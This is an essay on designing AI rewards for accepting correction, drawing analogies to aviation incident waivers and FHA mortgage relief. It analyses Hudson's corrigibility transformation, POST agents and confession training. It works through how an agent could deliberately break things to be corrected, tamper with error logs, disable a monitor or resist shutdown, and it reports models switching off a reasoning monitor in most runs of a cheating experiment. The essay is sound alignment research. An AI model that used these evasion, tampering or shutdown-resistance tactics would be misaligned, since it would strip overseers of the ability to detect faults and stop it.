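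The programme's defenders admitted that there was some abuse but thought it was small. NASA's managers examined a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report in only 175 cases. In 21 of those, the conduct was deliberate or fell outside the waiver for some other reason, so the FAA could have acted, but its staff apparently hadn't realised this. Congressman John Burton found that about 28 per cent of the halted cases had lapsed because the FAA didn't query NASA within the 45 days allowed. These figures suggest that poor administration weakened enforcement more than dishonest pilots did. They don't measure how many pilots took less care because they could file a report, since that would not show up as abuse.

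The two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only the person who reports, who must prove the report was on time. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which contains the current rules, requires the violation to have been "inadvertent and not deliberate" and not to have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must file the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation while waiving the penalty, so an honest pilot who makes a second mistake within five years may have no protection.

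The waiver removes a penalty but leaves a pilot no better off than one who followed the rules, so pilots have no reason to break a rule just to report it. The exclusion is for pilots who would gain from the violation itself, for instance by taking a forbidden shortcut, and who would otherwise file a form to avoid the penalty.

Even experts find it hard to tell which violations qualify. Rotor & Wing International calls the judgement "daunting" and identifies Ferguson v. NTSB, a 1982 court decision, as the long-standing guide. The court held that an inadvertent act is one that does not result from a purposeful choice. In its example, someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the very edge of the table has not, even if they never wanted it to spill. The exclusion therefore covers some carelessness as well as sabotage.

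### What an overseer would need to know

Suppose a programming agent deletes a file, its operators shut it down to repair the damage, and the designers want to reward the agent for the shutdown only if the deletion was an honest mistake. *Human Control* notes that the 2015 description of corrigibility refers to what an agent attempts, so a direct formal version would probably need a formal account of intent, and it cites one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, on their account, an agent acted in order to bring about an event if it would have acted differently had the event been bound to happen anyway.

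This test holds the chance of correction fixed, so Δp in the gain condition is zero and the agent deletes the file only if 0 > c, meaning that the deletion is worth doing for its own sake. If deleting the file frees disk space and speeds up the work, c is negative, so the agent would have deleted it anyway and the correction was a side effect. If the deletion only spoils the work, c is positive, and an agent that understood what it was doing must have deleted the file to get the correction.

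To apply the test, an overseer has to know what the agent expected the deletion to do, what else it could have done and how it valued the results. An agent that deleted the only copy of a file made a mistake if it believed the file was a spare, but not if it knew otherwise. The logs would show the same command in either case. The agent's stated reasoning may show what it believed, but an agent that expected someone to read that reasoning could leave the belief out.

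Unlike a relief agency, overseers of AI can run the same system again. They could give it 1,000 copies of a task with the reward for accepting correction and 1,000 without. If it fails 120 times with the reward and 80 times without, the reward probably accounts for about 40 of the failures. Economists wanted to make this comparison at Countrywide, but they needed to find similar borrowers elsewhere. The comparison doesn't identify which of the 120 failures the reward caused, and it assumes that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

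Carelessness is harder to exclude. An agent that skips a test saves effort, so it has a reason to skip the test even without a reward for accepting correction, and the formal definition doesn't count the omission as an attempt to get corrected. The court's rule about the coffee cup would count it, because the agent chose to skip the test. For AI, the court's rule may be more practical than the formal definition, because overseers can list the precautions an agent must take and check the logs for them, although the rule then covers only the precautions they thought to list.

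Overseers don't have to be right every time, but they do have to be better than chance. Suppose correction is worth 12 to the agent with the payment and 0 without it, and carrying on is worth 10. If overseers recognise a deliberate failure and refuse payment with probability d, causing one leads to a correction worth 12(1 − d) on average. Once d exceeds one in six, that is less than 10, so the agent gains nothing by failing deliberately, even if the failure itself does it no harm. If overseers wrongly refuse payment for an honest failure with probability f, correction after an honest failure is worth 12(1 − f) on average. Once f exceeds one in six, the agent has a reason to resist correction after an honest mistake. Overseers who guess refuse payment at the same rate for both kinds of failure, so they can't remove the incentive to fail deliberately without creating an incentive to resist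 correction.

Another approach is to examine the agent's incentives instead of the individual failure. *Human Control* uses causal diagrams in which an agent has a control incentive over an event if it can influence the event and benefit from doing so. Designers can look for this incentive in a description of the agent's goal and surroundings before anything goes wrong. Indifference methods remove the agent's control incentive over the shutdown instruction. *Human Control* favours defining human control by the agent's behaviour, since testers can check that without access to its internals. However, an overseer judging a single incident, such as a deleted file, may need that access.

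### Leaving people with part of the loss

An insurer can apply a deductible without judging motives. A driver who pays the first $1,000 of any repair loses money by having an accident, whatever caused it. A waiting period works similarly. If unemployment benefit is $500 a week and the first week is unpaid, a worker out of work for two weeks loses half the benefit, and one out of work for 26 weeks loses about 4 per cent. The rule discourages short claims much more than long ones, and short claims are the easiest to arrange on purpose.

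Taxes tied to past layoffs are the best-measured rule of this kind, and Duggan and colleagues found that they reduce job cuts. But employers can also lower the tax by disputing their former workers' unemployment claims.

A fixed loss is hardest on people with no savings. In *FHA and VA foreclosures could more than double by next fall* (Sexton, 2026), Donna Schmidt, who runs a mortgage servicing company, asks where a borrower who already spends half their income on the mortgage would find the $1,000 deductible if a hailstorm broke their windscreen. A poor driver can end up without a car because of a deductible that would only make a better-off driver more careful.

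VA mortgages have changed in a similar way since the relief programme for veterans closed. Under that programme, borrowers who fell behind could get a rate of 2.5 per cent. Schmidt says that servicers now move borrowers who default on 4 per cent loans to a market rate of about 7.125 per cent. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, that raises the monthly payment from about $1,430 to $2,020. The new offer gives borrowers no reason to default deliberately, but it also does little to help a borrower who has just lost half the household's income.

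### One relief option every 24 months

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages for many first-time buyers and pays for changes that help borrowers in trouble keep their homes. Since 1 October 2025, a borrower can receive only one permanent change every 24 months, rather than every 18 months as the FHA had planned. Borrowers must first complete a trial period of payments. FHA (2025) argued that the looser rules from the pandemic had set many borrowers up for failure and allowed others to abuse the process.

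Repeated claims had become common. HUD's *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025*, a report to Congress by the department that includes the FHA, shows that 40 per cent of borrowers who got relief in September 2025 were receiving at least their third option in five years, up from under 2 per cent in January 2018. Of those helped in the last quarter of the 2024 fiscal year, 58 per cent were behind again a year later.

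These numbers don't measure how many borrowers defaulted on purpose. The 58 per cent includes 17 points for people who were only 30 days late, and the rate had been higher, at 66 per cent, for those helped in 2009. HUD says some borrowers may be unable to keep up the payments. Schmidt's account fits both explanations. At first about 60 per cent of borrowers in the company's network failed the new trial plans, and Schmidt describes many of them as people who would make one payment, or none, and then get more relief. The failure rate later fell to between 40 and 50 per cent as these borrowers left the programme, so many of the remaining borrowers were still failing.

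HUD projects that the 24-month limit will save about $1 billion. It also forecasts more defaults and insurance claims in the short term, because borrowers who fall behind again too soon must sell or face foreclosure. Schmidt says the rule leaves some borrowers with no options.

A repeat limit discourages deliberate default because a borrower who claims relief now uses up protection they might need later. If relief is worth $8,000, a borrower with a 25 per cent chance of real hardship in the next two years gives up protection worth $2,000 by claiming now, while a secure borrower with a 5 per cent chance gives up only $400. The limit therefore does least to deter people who could easily have kept paying, who were the clearest cases of deliberate default at Countrywide. It works better against repeated claims, since even a secure borrower can collect only once in each period.

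### Why an AI would resist instead

A policyholder who bears part of a loss tries not to need help. If a driver has a $1,000 deductible and a dent that costs $900 to repair, the driver pays for the repair or lives with the dent, and neither choice harms the insurer. An AI system that bears part of the loss from correction can also reduce that loss by avoiding the people who would correct it, which leaves the fault in place and its overseers to suffer the consequences.

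The gain condition has a mirror image for acts that make correction less likely. If an act lowers the chance of correction by Δq and costs the agent c, the agent gains when

Δq(V − C) > c.

Partial coverage keeps V − C positive, so it always leaves some reward for such acts. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to an agent. It can break something on purpose, which raises the chance of correction by 50 percentage points, at a direct loss of 0.5. It can run an extra check on its work, which lowers the chance by 20 points, at a direct loss of 0.6. Or it can tamper with the error log, which also lowers the chance by 20 points, but at a direct loss of only 0.1. The table gives the agent's net gain or loss from each act.

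| Value of correction (C) | Break something | Run a check | Tamper with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 9 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −3.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Reducing C from 12 to 10 is enough to stop the sabotage. Reducing it to 9, a deductible of 1, makes tampering worthwhile but not checking. When C is 5, the agent gains from checking, but it gains 0.5 more from tampering. That difference is the same at every deductible, so designers have to make tampering harder than checking, for example by keeping the log on a machine the agent can't reach, or give the agent a goal that counts the damage itself as a loss.

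A very small deductible may be harmless. In this example, the agent leaves the log alone as long as it loses less than 0.5 from being corrected, and a deductible that small would protect against small errors in the compensation. It would not make the agent more careful, though, because the agent runs the check only when it loses more than 3 from being corrected. A more capable agent may also find an easier way to tamper, just as it may find an easier way to fail.

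Pilots were in a similar position before 1976. They could lose their licence for reporting a mistake, so they kept quiet, and the hazard remained for the next crew. The solution was to remove the penalty for honest mistakes that pilots reported promptly and keep it for mistakes they didn't report. Designers could similarly give an agent full compensation for faults that it discloses and none for faults that overseers discover. Disclosure would then be the better choice whenever there was some risk of discovery. The agent would still have little reason to prevent faults that it could disclose without penalty, so designers would give up some care in exchange for honesty. That is probably the right choice for a system that people need to be able to stop.

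A repeat limit copied directly from the FHA would give an agent a reason to cause its first correction and then a strong reason to resist the next. Suppose carrying on uncorrected is worth 10 to the agent, the first correction in a month is worth 12, and any later one is worth 0. The agent gains 2 by causing the first correction and loses 10 by accepting the second. The FHA can refuse a second round of relief and let the lender foreclose, but an overseer who finds a second fault in the same month still has to stop the machine. Designers who want a limit should apply it only to the amount above exact compensation. Later corrections would then be worth 10, the same as carrying on, and an agent that arranged its own failures could gain no more than 2 in a month.

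## Paying for readiness to be corrected instead of for each correction

A fire brigade that pays volunteers for each callout gives them a reason to start fires. Paying them for being on call instead avoids this. Designers can reward an AI agent in either way. An event payment rewards the agent only when it is corrected, while a readiness payment rewards it for being willing to accept correction, whether or not any comes. The agent can't get more of the readiness payment by failing, so nobody has to work out why a failure happened.

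An agent's willingness to be corrected is hard to observe when no correction comes. In the method that Hudson calls the corrigibility transformation, the agent has to declare its willingness. With every action, it also chooses whether to accept any update that arrives while it is acting, and the designers reward it for choosing to accept.

### The transformation step by step

Suppose an agent can either start work immediately or first spend some of its time disabling the signal that carries update requests. An update is likely and would replace the agent's goal with another. The table gives illustrative values for each combination of choices, first under the agent's original goal and then under the transformed one.

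| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work directly, refuse updates | 30 | 30 |
| Disable the signal, refuse updates | 28 | 28 |
| Disable the signal, accept updates | 28 | 29 |
| Work directly, accept updates | 3 | 31 |

The designers begin by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty. If it could not refuse, it would get 3 by leaving the signal on and 28 by disabling it, so it would disable it. Once it can refuse, working directly is worth 30, and disabling the signal only wastes 2. The agent might have found many ways to tamper with the signal, but it now has no reason to use them. The only resistance left to deal with is its choice to accept or refuse an update.

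The designers then score every action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did. Working directly counts as 30 and disabling the signal counts as 28.

They also make the agent myopic, meaning it optimizes only the reward for its current action. That reward estimates the action's total value under the original goal, including its later effects. The agent can therefore still plan long-term, but it gains nothing from being there to collect later rewards.

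Finally, the designers add a constant bonus, δ, whenever the agent chooses to accept. The full reward is

R_C = Q(s, a₀) + δ·1(accept).

Here s is the agent's situation, a₀ is its action combined with refusing updates, and Q is the estimated value of that combination under the original goal. The last term equals δ if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. When δ is 1, working directly and accepting updates is worth 31, the highest value in the table.

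Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that, in any set of situations, the agent's best actions would stay the same if official updates were guaranteed to leave its goal unchanged. An agent that avoided or sought updates would fail this test, because it would stop doing so once updates could not change its goal. The definition therefore covers both the second and third of the 2015 desiderata.

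Until an update arrives, the agent also achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the transformation, and no other corrigible goal would lead it to do better. It may even do better than the original agent, because it uses no resources to defend itself. These results assume that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson expects any exception to favour the corrigible agent, since people are likely to cooperate with it more readily.

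### Why the bonus gives no reason to fail

The agent in the earlier example gained by deleting a file it needed, because a reward for each correction made being corrected worth 12 to it, while carrying on was worth only 10. Under the transformation, with a δ of 2, leaving the file alone and accepting updates is worth 12, while deleting it and accepting updates is worth 11.5, because the deletion loses the agent 0.5. With a δ of 200, the values are 210 and 209.5, so the agent leaves the file alone in both cases.

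In the gain condition, the bonus raises the value of correction and the value of carrying on by the same amount, so it drops out of the payoff gap:

(C + δ) − (V + δ) = C − V.

Designers can therefore be generous with a readiness payment, whereas an event payment has to be the right size.

The same equation shows that the bonus can't close a gap that already exists. Suppose the designers give the agent a bonus of 2 for choosing to accept but score it on what actually happens, so that a correction still loses it 10. The agent accepts only if it thinks the chance of a request is below 20 per cent, and it would still gain from an easy way to block the signal. Scoring each action as if the agent had refused brings the gap to zero. The bonus then makes accepting the better of two otherwise equal choices.

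Utility indifference also gives a corrected agent what it would have expected without correction, but under the 2015 formula the agent could raise that amount. In the coin example, it did so by building an arm that pressed the button on tails. Hudson's formula uses what the agent would expect if it refused updates, and the agent chooses whether to refuse them before the coin lands. An arm that sent an update request after tails would have no effect on an agent that refused updates. The agent expects 5 with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build one. It would also gain nothing by committing itself to wipe its records after a bad day.

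One variant of the method could bring the incentive back. Some updates improve an agent's abilities as well as changing its goal, so accepting them might serve its original goal better than refusing. Hudson suggests scoring each action in these cases by whichever choice is worth more, accepting or refusing. Suppose engineers upgrade an agent only after a crash, and the upgrade raises the value of its work from 30 to 35. If the crash loses 1 unit of value, crashing on purpose scores 34 under this variant and 29 under the standard formula, while working normally scores 30. Designers who don't want an agent to arrange its own corrections should keep the standard formula, even though the agent will then do nothing to obtain upgrades that would help it.

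### What the construction assumes

It is odd to let an agent refuse correction without penalty when it should never refuse. Operators might want a second switch that the agent cannot overrule, but the agent's original goal would then give it a reason to avoid that switch. Hudson wanted the gridworld agents to avoid unofficial switches, which is sensible if outsiders might try to shut the agent down. It is less desirable if the official channel breaks and an engineer has to cut the power.

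The method also requires that blocking the signal leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Suppose disabling the signal frees enough memory to make the disabled version worth 30.5 instead of 28. Disabling it and accepting updates then scores 31.5, more than the 31 for leaving it intact. A larger δ wouldn't help, because the agent receives it either way. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage blocking when it leaves the agent no worse off, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the signal does. Holtman's factory agent and Carey's robot had the same weakness.

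The agent also needs good estimates of what would happen if it refused. An error in these estimates can't make it prefer refusing to accepting, because the same estimate counts towards both. But if its estimate of the value of disabling the signal were 3 too high, it would disable the signal. Good estimates may be hard to learn, since a well-trained agent almost never refuses and so rarely sees the result. Hudson offers two partial remedies. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so the agent can learn from those steps whichever it chose. Designers can also make acceptance take effect only some of the time during training, so that the agent sees what happens when an update doesn't go through.

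Myopia may be the hardest condition to guarantee. An agent that earns δ at every step earns it only while it is running. If δ is 1 and the agent values each step's reward at 95 per cent of the one before, the bonuses from the next step onwards are worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19.

Shutdown would end any future bonuses, so an agent that cared about them would have a reason to avoid shutdown. The bonus for accepting shutdown would have created that reason. Hudson argues that it is reasonable to treat myopia as the default and long-term goals as something training has to instil, but concedes that nobody can be certain what changes inside a neural network. The argument is weaker for a system that earlier training has taught to plan ahead.

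Hudson extends the method to the fourth desideratum, which concerns agents that build other agents. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of anything it builds, and it is penalized for building agents that lack the same property. The extension requires a list of the actions that create such agents. The paper assumes that designers have one, and suggests that for now it could cover training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible.

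### A monitor that models could switch off

The 2026 version of Hudson's paper adds an experiment with three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each attempted 64 programming problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests no honest solution can pass. The prompt included an instruction to cheat and a warning that a monitor would read the models' reasoning, and that their code would not run if the monitor detected a plan to cheat.

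In one condition, the models' goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and they had a command that switched the monitor off. They used it in 73 per cent of runs. GLM used it in every run, Kimi in 88 per cent and GPT-OSS, which often refused, in 33 per cent. In another condition, the prompt described the transformed goal instead, and the models switched the monitor off in two of 192 runs (1 per cent).

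The models also stopped hiding their reasoning. When Kimi had no command for disabling the monitor, it had tried to disguise its plans in 42 per cent of cases, but with the transformed goal this fell to 0.2 per cent. The models still cheated in about 92 per cent of runs, and the monitor still caught the cheating almost every time. They pursued the original goal while leaving themselves open to being stopped, which is what the transformation is meant to achieve.

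This result is less impressive because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that simply follows instructions would leave the monitor on. A plain order not to touch it might have worked just as well, as clearer instructions did in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests, but the paper reports no such comparison.

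Prompting also cannot show what training on the transformed reward would do. The experiment gave the models no bonus for accepting correction and didn't train them, so it doesn't test whether a language model could learn to estimate the value of refusing, or whether it would stay myopic. It also doesn't test whether rewarding readiness avoids teaching models to fail, because the models were prompted to cheat. The evidence about training comes from Hudson's two gridworlds, where agents trained this way accepted nearly every correction. Hudson expects training to instil the behaviour more robustly than a prompt does, which further experiments could test.

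### Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that need no compensation for accepting shutdown. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. A POST agent that makes paperclips prefers six paperclips to five if both runs last an hour. But it has no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however many paperclips each produces, and would choose between them at random. Its preferences are incomplete, so the theorems showing that agents will usually care when they are shut down don't apply to it.

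Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between runs of different lengths. This is a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give agents the right goals and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The first two defences depend on complicated human preferences. The third is much simpler, so it should be easier to train.

In practice, agents rarely choose between runs of fixed length, because most of their actions only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent will never give anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. In the paper's example, a paperclip-making agent can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it. The table shows its total output in each case, with the probability in brackets.

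| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) |
| Resist | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) |

Resisting shutdown produces 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it produces 1.2, so an agent that maximised its expected output would resist. A POST agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both columns, so it allows shutdown.

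For the same reason, the agent won't cause a shutdown. Thornley notes that it never seeks shutdown when doing so means giving something up. Even a large reward for being shut down wouldn't change this. If the designers added 100 for being shut down after one step, both numbers in the first column would rise by 100 and the difference between them would stay the same. The agent never weighs being shut down against carrying on, so a higher payoff for shutdown gives it no incentive to cause one.

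This protection covers only shutdown. Overriding an agent's answer or changing its goal doesn't necessarily affect how long it runs, so rewarding a POST agent for accepting such a correction could still give it an incentive to make mistakes. Hudson's method also applies to goal changes.

### Recklessness and unlikely events

An agent that ignores its chance of being shut down has little reason to avoid things that get it shut down. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and then a further $100 if it is still running. Working leads to an early shutdown 1 per cent of the time and stealing 99 per cent of the time. On average, working brings in about $100 and stealing about $3. The POST agent still steals, because stealing earns more whether it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) or not ($102 rather than $101).

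Exact compensation had a similar effect on the programming agent that stopped checking its code. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, teach it to care about not stealing, and repeat this as often as needed. That is a good answer for a theft that a bank can reverse, but it doesn't help with damage that nobody can undo.

POST agents can also manage the news. Before learning how a coin has landed, such an agent may build a robot that will resist shutdown for it if the result is favourable, or commit itself to seeking shutdown if the result is unfavourable. Thornley points out that the agent has to bind itself in advance, because it won't spend resources on resisting or seeking shutdown once it knows the result. Building the robot takes resources that the agent could have spent on its goal, and if it takes enough of them, the agent no longer has an incentive to build it.

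Hudson objects that an agent of this kind can base its choices mainly on what it expects in very unlikely events, and so perform poorly or resist. Thornley's own paper contains an example. Suppose the agent would take resisting and surviving to the second step as evidence of its own power, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting now looks better in one column and worse in the other. If the agent weights both columns equally, resisting scores 0 + 10 and not resisting scores 1 + 3, so it resists.

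Thornley answers that the agent would hardly try to resist shutdown. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent might then expect 11 paperclips. The feeble attempt raises its chance of survival only from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent, so people would almost certainly still be able to shut it down. This deals with the resistance but not with the poor performance, because the agent has still given up a paperclip for an outcome that its action made barely more likely.

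Hudson's agent has a related fault. It scores its actions as if it had refused all updates, so it plans as though none will come and might start a month-long project an hour before a scheduled shutdown. Thornley criticizes the earlier designs of Armstrong and Holtman for this. The designers of a POST agent can choose how much weight to give each possible shutdown time, so they can have it plan for an early shutdown if one is likely.

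### Training models to choose at random

To train agents this way, researchers give them the same problem many times and reduce the reward whenever an agent chooses a run length it has chosen before. The agents can't see or remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

*Towards shutdownable agents: generalizing stochastic choice* describes tests of this method on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training problem offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose a long run 99.5 per cent of the time and Llama 79 per cent. After training, both models chose long runs about half the time on new kinds of problem and almost never picked a bad run.

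The researchers then gave the models 500 problems of a type they had not trained on, in which they could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. Paying always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible shutdown time, so a model that behaved as Thornley predicts would never pay. With training, the average probability of paying fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. For both models, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on fewer than one in a hundred afterwards.

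Both models ended well below 50 per cent, so the change is more than a drift towards random answers. But a model that pays 30 per cent of the time is still far from never paying. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every shutdown time, so it had learned a cruder rule than the intended one. The result is evidence only about resisting shutdown, because paying in the main test could only make shutdown later. It doesn't show whether the models would pay to bring shutdown about.

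Thorstad objects that researchers measure the usefulness of such agents by comparing an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. In a gridworld where pressing a button keeps the agent running long enough to reach more coins, an agent trained this way presses it half the time, even if there are a million coins. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, although there is no limit to how many coins it can miss compared with an ordinary agent.

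Thornley answers the objection about random choice by arguing that deployed agents will never be certain how long a run will last, so they won't choose its length at random. But the agent still won't spend five minutes to secure another week of valuable work if the only benefit is a later shutdown. Designers can limit this problem by defining shutdown narrowly, as the arrival of a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting robot would then still wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road, because being hit by a car wouldn't count as shutdown.

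### Deference ranked above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The first objective gives the agent +1 if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.

This rewards the agent for being ready to be corrected. It gets +1 for waiting, whether the person then approves the action or orders it to stop, so it gains nothing extra by provoking an order to stop. Because the agent also has an objective of telling the truth, it can't gain by using false reports to frighten people into switching it off.

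Over many rounds, the reward raises the same problem as Hudson's bonus. Unless the designers keep rewarding the agent after shutdown, it earns another +1 for every further round in which it waits for approval, so a patient agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, and perhaps to mislead people to do so. The proof for many rounds rules this out by assuming that the agent always loses more by breaking a safety rule now than it could gain later.

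That assumption is very restrictive. Let w be the weight of the fourth objective, avoiding irreversible effects, and γ the discount factor. The smallest of the losses that the proof relies on is less than w. It must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is a bound on the agent's total score in a round. The three objectives above the fourth have larger weights, so B is more than 4w. The condition can therefore hold only if

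w > 8wγ/(1 − γ),

which requires γ to be below 1/9. The guarantee covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. They are almost as myopic as Hudson's agents, but they have no long-term estimate built into their reward to help them plan.

The design also requires a lot of work from people, because the agent waits for approval whenever it can. An assistant that takes thousands of small steps an hour would need a person or another system to approve each one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is theoretical and includes no training experiments. It describes itself as a guide to what developers should try to measure, not as a finished method for language models.

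### Paying for honest reports of faults

The distinction between rewarding each correction and rewarding readiness to be corrected also applies when an AI system reports its own faults. A developer who rewards a model for every fault it reports gives it an incentive to commit faults or make them up. Rewarding accuracy avoids this, because an accurate report of no faults gets the same reward as an accurate report of several.

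OpenAI's 2025 confession training takes this second approach. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report for honesty, whether or not there is a fault to admit, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and confesses earns no more for its report than one that behaves well and truthfully says so. But if the cheating fools whoever grades the answer, the model also keeps the reward for the answer. Confession can therefore reveal cheating without discouraging it, much as the aviation waiver produced reports without giving pilots a new reason to take care.

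The reward also has to be equally reliable whether or not something went wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of true confessions but only 80 per cent of true statements that nothing went wrong, because it is harder to prove that nothing happened. If an accepted report earns a reward of 1, a model gains 0.15 on average by having something to confess. If the fault lowers the reward for the model's answer by less than that, training would favour the fault. Developers can check for this by comparing how often the judge accepts true reports of each kind.

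Event payments are harder to avoid when developers want a model to reveal that its goals differ from theirs. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish explored offering to pay models for revealing such misalignment. Suppose a misaligned model expects to lose 5 by revealing itself, because its developers will then change its goals. A payment of 6 would persuade it to speak up. But a well-behaved model that had some use for the money could also collect 6 by falsely claiming to be misaligned.

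Paying 6 for any answer would remove the reason for false claims, but the misaligned model would then get 6 by staying silent and only 1 by revealing itself. Confession training can reward both kinds of honest answer because a judge can compare the report with what the model did, but nobody can yet reliably check a model's statement that it has no hidden goals. A developer could instead pay only for claims that come with evidence, such as a test in which the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. A well-behaved model might still fake the behaviour, so researchers would need to look for it in records the model produced before it knew about the offer.
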